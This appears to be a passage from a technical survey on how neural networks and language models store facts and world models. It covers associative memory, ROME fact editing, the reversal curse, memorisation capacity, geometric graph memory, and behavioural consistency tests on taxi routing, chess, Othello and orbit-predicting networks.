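| Sum: the memory | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |

For France, the top row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (1, 1), which is Paris. The same calculation for Japan gives Tokyo. Recall is exact because the two keys have zero overlap.

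Both facts contribute to all four weights, so damaging any one weight would affect both. This is why Hinton and colleagues wrote in 1986 that nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is stored. But this overlap depends on the keys. If the keys were (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, each fact would have its own column.

If the pairs are stored again with Japan's key changed to (1, 0), which overlaps with France's by 0.6, the query for France returns Paris plus 0.6 of Tokyo, or (1.6, 0.4). This interference is the same as the crosstalk in Smolensky's tables, and with many overlapping keys it could produce wrong answers. The memory also responds to countries that were never stored. If Belgium's key is (0, 1), it overlaps with France's by 0.8 and not at all with Japan's, so the memory returns 0.8 of Paris, which is the wrong capital. If the values had been continents, the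 memory would have correctly placed Belgium in Europe. Interference and generalisation are the same effect, and Hinton and colleagues point out that keys with no overlap prevent both.

Training can adjust the weights until the errors on the stored pairs disappear, instead of adding up products like this. With the overlapping keys, the rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) return exactly Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan.

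### Searching for a fact's location

In a transformer, each layer contains an attention step followed by a small plain network with two tables of weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that the second table works as an associative memory, an idea that goes back to models by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. Such a memory returns a stored value when given a key. Here the key is the activity of the units just before the second table when the model reaches the end of a name, such as "Space Needle".

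To find which layers matter, they ran the model GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 facts:

1. They ran it normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activation vectors.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, which usually spoiled the answer "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one of the original vectors, to see how much of the right answer's probability came back.

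The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers contributed much more at that position than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the facts to the end of the sentence.

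They tested this by editing the weights. To make a key *k*\* return a new value *v*\*, their method, ROME, replaces *W* with

*W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)·*k*\*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys the memory usually receives. The change uses *C* to limit its effect on those keys, so that it alters other facts as little as possible.

In the small example, suppose we want to change the capital of France to Lyon, whose value is (−1, 1). The vector *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0, 1.25), whose overlap is 1 with France's key and 0 with Japan's. The edit multiplies this vector by Lyon's value minus Paris's, (−2, 0), and the rows of the memory become (1, −2) and (−1, 2). France now returns Lyon, and Japan still returns Tokyo. But the answer for Belgium also changes, from (0.5, 2) to (−2, 2), even though the edit was meant only for France.

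In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made a false answer more probable than the true one essentially every time, and 96% of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. For instance, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before.

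Meng and colleagues took this success as confirmation that the facts were in the layers they had edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for each of 652 facts known to the model GPT-J. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range still worked. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

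A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running activation vector, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the other layers' additions. Tracing may correctly show where information about a fact passes through the model. But a successful edit shows only that the edited weights can control the answer, not that they held the original fact. The same caution applies to other studies that change a component and conclude that it was the source of the behaviour.

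### What else an edit changes

If a footballer changes teams, some related facts should change too, such as the player's league, while the player's nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes these wanted and unwanted ripple effects. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and found that methods that change the weights got fewer than half of the related facts right. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

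Later methods have solved part of the problem. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. With the two newer methods, the edit always carried over to other names for the same subject, but it carried over to logically implied facts only 21% and 26% of the time. With the older method, MEMIT, the rates were 13% for other names and 19% for implied facts. The newer edits therefore apply to the subject and not just to one name for it, but they usually don't update the facts that follow from them.

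An edit seems to disturb other facts more when their activation vectors are similar to the edited fact's, as in the four-number memory. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicted which facts an edit would disturb considerably better than an earlier measure did, by using the entanglement between facts' internal representations. Another way to implant a fact is to train the model further on invented articles and textbooks written as if the fact were true. This works for more complicated facts, but *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that without special precautions the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

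### The reversal curse

Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction. If they changed what the model said about the Space Needle, they needed a second edit to change what it said about Seattle's iconic landmark. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that ordinary training has the same limitation. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When facts were taught with the name first and the model was given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

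The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This comparison is less reliable because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data.

The models could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so their failure was in retrieving facts from the weights, not in logic. A database would not fail in this way, since a program can search a table of parents and children by either column.

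The first version of the country memory shows how this can happen. If we multiply the Paris vector down the columns of the table instead of along the rows, we get (1.2, 1.6), which is twice France's key. The weights contain the reverse fact, but a network only runs its layers forwards. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that the reversal curse also arises because the model represents the same concept differently when reading about it than when predicting it. Hinton's family-tree network also represented the same person with one pattern in the question and another in the answer.

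In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by also training them on reversed text that kept names intact. The controlled study *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions. It attributes the curse to left-to-right training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

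Training a model to answer reversed questions need not produce a single stored fact that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each sentence during training and made the model fill them in. On one set of invented facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 100%. When they never hid the item that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell back to zero. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In one kind of model, a linear probe given the difference between two facts' vectors could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. The models appear to have stored a fact and its reverse separately, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between them.

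In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data instead of reversed facts. A model with a billion weights then answered half of the reversed questions correctly. They proved why this can work for a one-layer transformer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in the part of the weight table that leads from wives to husbands, but the opposite part still doesn't distinguish one wife from another. The added sentences fill in the parts that lead from each name to itself. Training tends towards a simple table, and the simplest one that fits all these sentences also has the correct reverse links. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model must already represent the two relations as inverses.

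Larger models still have the problem in a weaker form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to the answer. But without time to reason, they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked reworded and reversed questions. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

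Reversed questions were harder for the model than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues infer that the model has stored the reversed fact but can't retrieve it. The model may instead check each option in the direction it learned. If the options for "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" include Tom Cruise, the model only has to recall who his mother is. Either way, the weights don't store facts as a database does, because whether the model can use a fact depends on the form of the question.

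### How much fits

Researchers measure storage capacity in bits per parameter, and nearly all parameters are weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model must have memorised anything it could predict about them. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not store memorised data.

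*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, based on models trained on invented facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) adds that the models reached this figure when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and about half of it when each occurred 100 times. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each reduced the figure from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7.

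At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. A language model therefore can't store all its training data word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns.

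### Memorising a graph as a map

These estimates and the four-number memory both suggest that networks store a fact with no pattern behind it as an entry to look up. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that networks often store such facts geometrically instead.

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a road in that order, and a network has to learn only which towns are neighbours. In a lookup memory, each town has an arbitrary vector, and a separate table of weights, *W*, records which pairs are neighbours. The score for towns *u* and *v* is *Φ*(*u*)ᵀ*WΦ*(*v*), where *Φ*(*u*) is the vector for *u*. The score is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, so the memory doesn't show that C is closer to A than D is.

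A geometric memory needs no table because the vectors themselves hold the facts, and the score is *Φ*(*u*)·*Φ*(*v*). Let the towns be A (0.47, 0.47), B (0.77, 0.29), C (0.77, −0.29) and D (0.47, −0.47). Neighbours then score 0.5, towns two steps apart score about 0.2, and A and D score 0. The scores reflect distance along the whole road, even though every fact was about two adjacent towns. This memory is less precise, however, because B scores higher with itself than with either neighbour.

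Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory a network forms by using a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central point. They trained transformers on every link in one fixed graph, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained the transformers to produce the whole path from the centre when given the point at its far end. They then tested the transformers on this task with the remaining paths, whose links the models had learned only one at a time.

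The first step is the hard part because, with 10,000 paths, the network has to choose among 10,000 points next to the centre, only one of which leads to the given end. With a lookup memory, it would have to trace the path back from the end, link by link, before answering. This should be extremely difficult to learn when training only checks whether the final result is right, because a procedure with one wrong step scores no better than a completely wrong one. Transformers do fail at a version of the task where each prompt lists the links of a new graph, even a small one.

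On fixed graphs with up to 50,000 points, the networks chose the correct first step of untrained paths far more often than chance, and in some cases every time. They did so even when training on paths covered only the first step, so the later steps could not have helped. The vector for the end of a path was close to the vector for its first point, so the network could find the answer in one comparison, by choosing the point next to the centre whose vector was most similar to that of the given end. When the researchers froze the points' vectors at random values, which left only a lookup memory, the networks failed.

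### Why the usual explanations fail

The network's map does not seem to depend on training to find paths, because the same geometry appeared in networks trained only on single links. None of their training examples showed that the two ends of a path were related, yet after a little further training on first steps, these networks were highly accurate on untrained paths.

The network also had enough capacity to store the links as a lookup table, so a lack of room does not explain why it built a map. An earlier theorem implies that a network with vectors of about 400 numbers can store roughly 160,000 associations, more than these graphs required. On small graphs, networks with frozen vectors learned all the links as a table. The geometry also appeared without weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

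The geometric map is also no easier to learn than a lookup table. In wide networks trained on small graphs, a lookup table formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100.

The last explanation is compression. A map is much shorter than a lookup table when the facts contain a pattern, as those of addition do. But a path-star graph has about as many links as points, so listing the links takes about as much space as giving each point a position. By the researchers' measures, the lookup table was at most twice as complex as the map. They acknowledge that the map might still be simpler by some subtler measure, which is why the paper's title calls the cause unclear.

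They can partly explain where the map comes from. A table of which points are neighbours can be broken down into patterns of different strengths, like the table of seasons that produced a circle. For the four towns, the vectors above come from the two patterns with positive strengths, 1.62 and 0.62. The strongest patterns describe the overall shape of a graph. Multiplying the table by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of points, and multiplying by the table again gives the number of three-step routes. Each multiplication makes the strongest patterns more dominant, so a network that keeps mainly these patterns retains information about distant points.

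The tendency to keep the strongest patterns is called spectral bias. Earlier explanations relied on an outside pressure, such as vectors too short to hold all the patterns. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a very simple network with vectors of 100 numbers, far more than its small graphs required, and no penalty on large weights. It still kept only a few of the strongest patterns, and just two for a ring or a grid. Their analysis, which includes only part of a proof, suggests that ordinary training gradually removes the weaker patterns and then stops changing the vectors. However, this simple network cannot form the usual kind of lookup table, so it is still an open question why a transformer, which could use either a lookup table or a map, ends up with a map. The transformers' maps were less tidy than the simple network's, perhaps because transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

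### Memorising and modelling

In these experiments, memorising associations produced a map of the whole graph, which the network could use to answer questions that can't be answered from any single association. People who say that language models only retrieve memorised associations usually treat this as an alternative to having a world model, so the result supports those who look for world models. It also supports Hinton's view that general-purpose units can learn their own structure from examples, since nobody built the map in and no training example described it.

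The result is a problem for some arguments on both sides. Sutskever's argument that prediction leads to a model of the world depends partly on compression, but this map formed even though it is not much more compact than a list. People who expect language-like symbols will find no expression in the map for a path or for the rule "go back to the centre". The map contains only distances, which are approximate and can suggest links that don't exist. Distances are also a poor way to record facts with several kinds of relation. A family tree, for example, has to distinguish an aunt from a mother, which a single measure of closeness cannot do.

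A map would also be harder to edit than a list, because moving one point changes its distance to all the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point to a sign of this difficulty in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which studied edits to a small transformer that had memorised a graph.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models trained on ordinary text. The experiments used small and medium-sized networks and arbitrary symbols, and on the large graphs the networks needed every link in both directions because of the reversal curse. Language models rarely see facts so evenly in both directions. Their one-way recall, and the fact that edits spread poorly to related facts, suggest that they store many facts as separate entries, while the rough map of the world in Llama 2 suggests that some of their memory is geometric. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that nobody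 yet has a clear way to separate the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers.

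## Behavioural tests of consistency and transfer

Behavioural tests use only a network's outputs, so unlike probes and edits, they do not require access to its activations. They work even when nobody knows where or how the network stores the state. For game-playing networks such as Othello-GPT, the usual test is to count how often the predicted move is legal, but a network can score very well on it with a badly wrong model of the game.

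### Why legal moves are not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

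If a model got the set of legal moves exactly right in every position, it would also get every longer sequence right. The example shows that this doesn't hold for models that are only nearly right.

Telling two states apart may require looking several moves ahead. If column 1 has room for one more disc on one board and two more on another, playing there once is legal on both boards, but playing there twice is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some continuation separates any two states that really differ. Vafa and colleagues use this idea in two tests:

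- **Compression** uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does, and 0 if the model allows some continuation after one history but not after the other.
- **Distinction** uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model also allows after the first history and forbids after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the states.

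The test counts only the shortest continuations that separate two boards, so a model gets no credit for the billions of continuations the boards share. The random Connect Four program scores perfectly on compression because it allows the same moves after every history, but its distinction recall is zero.

### A taxi network with an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

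At least 96% of the routes the networks produced for new pairs of endpoints were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The networks did much worse on the consistency tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
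| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers drew the map that a network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a new street only when no real street could explain a turn. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that passed over other streets, and some labelled northwest that ran east. The researchers also changed turns at random in correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

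The researchers then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with another legal one. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69% with detours at 1% of turns, and to 8% with detours at 10%. The random-walk network had no trouble with detours at 10% of turns, and 74% of its routes were still valid with detours at 75% of turns.

The detours are better evidence than the distinction scores. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes learns to avoid legal turns that waste time, so it can score low on recall without mistaking an open street for a closed one. But after a detour, any legal route to the destination counts as a success.

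The random-walk network is harder to interpret. It failed the compression test on half of the states and implied an impossible map, yet it handled detours well. The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if even one continuation crosses the 1% threshold after only one of them. A network can apparently fail this test and still track its location well enough for the task.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games passed both tests and made almost no illegal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed both tests and made illegal moves immediately after detours. Language models also did poorly when tested on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression, because its answers about which further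 clues were possible often differed between two equivalent sets of clues.

### What examples can teach

These tests require a model to allow every legal continuation and forbid every illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that no method that learns only from examples can guarantee this. They cite a 1967 theorem by Gold, which covers even the simple languages that finite-state machines can recognise.

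For example, suppose that a language consists of rows of the letter *a*, either up to some maximum length or of any length, and that a learner has seen rows of up to 40 letters. If it concludes that there is no maximum when the maximum is in fact 40, no further example will correct the mistake. If it never concludes this, it will be wrong whenever there is no maximum. Examples labelled as illegal would solve this problem, but a collection of legal games or grammatical sentences contains none.

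The theorem rules out a method that works for every language in such a class. A particular network could still learn chess if it happens to be biased toward the right kind of rule. But the theorem makes it less surprising when a network trained on sensible routes fails to learn which silly ones are legal.

Producing only legal sequences is an easier goal. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that this is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions. Balogh and Jelasity therefore test only for soundness. A network is sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence that can be continued. A single counterexample refutes soundness, and the definition needs no probability threshold.

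### Chess opponents that provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks of 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each network then played black against an opponent that always moved legally but tried to provoke an illegal reply. On each turn, the opponent chose the legal move after which the network would give the most probability to illegal replies.

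The table covers networks with standard training, which teaches them to predict the next move. Each network played 1,000 games, and every game began with ten moves from a training game. A game counts as a failure if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The provoking opponent in these games adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity's main version considered only the most probable illegal reply and gave similar results.

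| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random legal moves | Failures against the provoking opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 million by the program Stockfish | 99.77% | 15% | 64% |
| 16 million by people online | 99.85% | 11% | 48% |

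None of the 24 networks was sound, nor were any of the 24 others with a different transformer design. More training data helped in every case. The networks trained on 10 million random games and those trained on 16 million human games made legal moves at almost the same rate in ordinary play, but their failure rates were very different.

The network trained on human games seems to have done better partly because it steered play towards familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves, their main opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after ten random moves by each side, and to 86% after thirty.

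Some of the failures are weak evidence about whether the networks learned the rules of chess. In the network trained on 10 million random games, about half of the failures that the main opponent provoked were wrong predictions that the game had ended. Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these networks have no abstract board that is independent of the game's length. But this type of transformer learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the training length stay untrained. Some of the other 24 networks, which encode place differently, could still predict legal moves past 150 moves.

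When the networks broke a rule, they often chose a piece that could not move, for example because it was shielding the king from check. Trying to move a piece from an empty square would clearly show that a network had tracked the board incorrectly, but choosing a piece that cannot move could also mean that the network tracked the position correctly and misapplied the rules.

### Whether the decoded board matters

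Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a linear probe reads from a network has anything to do with its moves. They concluded that in most of the networks it has no causal role, for four reasons:

- An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe did make the probe less accurate, but it was poor at provoking illegal moves.
- Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves made the probe almost perfect for the larger collections, but hardly improved soundness.
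- The changes to the activation vector that would most affect the probe were nearly at right angles to those that would most affect the predicted move.
- In networks trained on the larger collections, most of the illegal moves that the probe-confusing opponent provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe reported.

This seems to contradict Karvonen's experiments, in which removing a piece from a chess network's internal board changed its moves. A likely explanation is that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. By then the network has almost finished computing its move, so information about the board may be left over from earlier layers that did use it. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT, by contrast, started in its fourth layer. Right angles are also weak evidence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway.

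Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the network's internal representation of the board, so their results don't rule out that it plays a causal role in earlier layers. They do show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play. For one network, the probe was right on almost every square, yet the network made illegal moves when an opponent led it into unusual positions.

### Which situations a network treats alike

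A network that has learned the state of a game should be able to use it for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe". A small set of examples fits many rules, so the rule a network learns from them depends on its own tendencies. A network that has learned a world model should tend towards rules that depend on the state.

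For a simple test, they used a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each symbol moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at position 3. After training networks to predict the walker's next step, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1.
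2. They trained a copy of the network further on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. They recorded the label it predicted for other sequences.
4. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples, starting from a fresh copy each time.

One score measures how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same label. The other measures how often sequences that end in different states get different labels. On both, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect score on the first.

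With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states, although all its predicted steps were legal. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. In Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

The Othello networks partly grouped positions by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was less likely to distinguish such boards (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the full board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned which differences between boards matter for predicting the next move because it had been trained on that task.

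These scores may not measure what they are supposed to. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, at least as well as the trained one. But when both had to learn to tell which player had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Training on moves had taught it something useful about the board that the scores did not measure.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better combined scores on the probe also transferred better to new questions about the board, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published tables, the correlations between combined score and accuracy on three such questions are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher score went with worse transfer. The negative correlations are largely due to one untrained recurrent network with an extreme score, but the figures still don't support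 using the probe to predict transfer.

### Orbits without gravity

In the same study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits also learns the law of force that explains them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides.

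The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so predicting a position became like predicting a word. The predictions were excellent, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the forces along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of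 systems, and one of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include the distance. The program found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The strange formulas show only that the network's predictions followed no simple law. The search could use only a few operations, including sine and cosine, and it would return some odd expression for any set of bad predictions, so the formulas don't mean that the network followed strange laws.

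The test of force strength was also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network can't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two force values from each test system, and they got another wrong formula when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. This problem doesn't explain the failure on our own solar system, because there they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removed the effect of mass.

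### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the network received and used its data. The first problem they identify is the division of positions into bins. Each of the 7,000 symbols starts with a random vector, so the symbols for two neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together. In the original network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' vectors with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

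In small experiments with a swinging point, the map's error was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of data. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

A network that takes the coordinates themselves as input does not need to learn a map, but small errors grow when it predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the next input. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from inaccurate inputs. Networks trained this way predicted orbits better than the best networks with bins.

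These networks still did not learn a Newtonian model when given 100 past positions as input. A linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, this reversed, and the probe recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough to predict the next one by Newton's laws because they give the planet's location and velocity, but they are much less useful for fitting an ellipse.

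The result for forces is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a planet's last two positions along one axis are 10.0 and 10.9. Without any force, it would reach 11.8 next. If the network predicts 11.7, the difference of −0.1 gives the acceleration, and therefore the force for a planet of fixed mass. Each of the force's two components is thus close to a weighted sum of the network's input and output. A linear probe should find them in almost any network that predicts well from two positions, so the result does not meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement that no simple map recovers the model from the output.

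The ellipse is better evidence of something the network itself computed. Rotating an orbit by half a turn reverses the sign of every coordinate but leaves the orbit's size unchanged, so no weighted sum of the coordinates can give the size.

Liu and colleagues also made the task easier. In their simulations, the sun never moved, its pull was always the same, and they used only one time interval. They used probes to look for forces but did not test whether their networks could learn to predict forces from a few examples, the test the original network had failed. Their reply explains much of that failure but does not show that the new networks would pass.

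This changes the meaning of the original result. An ellipse is a correct and compact description of an orbit, and a network that tracks one has a world model of the data it received. The long-input network also predicted more accurately than the two-position one, so training on prediction did not favour learning forces. Newton's law is better only for tasks that go beyond the training data, such as working out what happens if the sun becomes heavier.

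### Keeping the bins

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later tried to improve the predictions while keeping the 7,000 bins. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, they also trained their transformer to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU² (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), although the results varied greatly between training runs. The network didn't use the reported value when forecasting, so learning to report it must have changed the rest of the network.

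Christou and colleagues then gave each network 25 examples of the force along an orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average rose from 0.34 for the ordinary network to 0.54 for one that received positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal state should change over time. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, which is a large error. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the average fell to 0.41.

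These force results come from a single initial training run of each network. They suggest that choosing suitable coordinates helps even with bins, but nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose transformer trained to predict orbits then uses Newton's law on new tasks.

### Control without accurate prediction

The gap between performance and consistency found in orbit networks, which only observe, also occurs in systems that act. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems that learn to predict how their internal state will change after an action, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They compared the state each system predicted several steps ahead, from the planned actions alone, with the state it reached by observing the results of those actions. If the system's model is faithful, the two states should be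 the same.

None of the three passed consistently. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate, especially when working from images. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of the image tasks because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model.

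These results are compatible with the theorems linking competence to world models, because those theorems require success at a wide range of goals. A system trained for one task can learn good actions directly. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were unrelated across tasks.

### How far the results reach

Most of the networks in these tests are small by current standards. The chess networks have 86 million weights, and the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion. Each learned a single domain from random starting weights. Their failures refute the claim that accurate next-step prediction always produces a consistent world model, but they can't show what a much larger network trained on many subjects would learn.

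More data reliably made the chess networks more robust, so some of the failures may disappear with scale. The taxi and Othello networks learned the rules better from random examples than from sensible ones, because random examples include legal steps that no sensible person would take. Ordinary text is probably more like the sensible examples, since people mostly write about things worth doing, but it also contains explanations of rules and descriptions of mistakes, which the taxi network never received.

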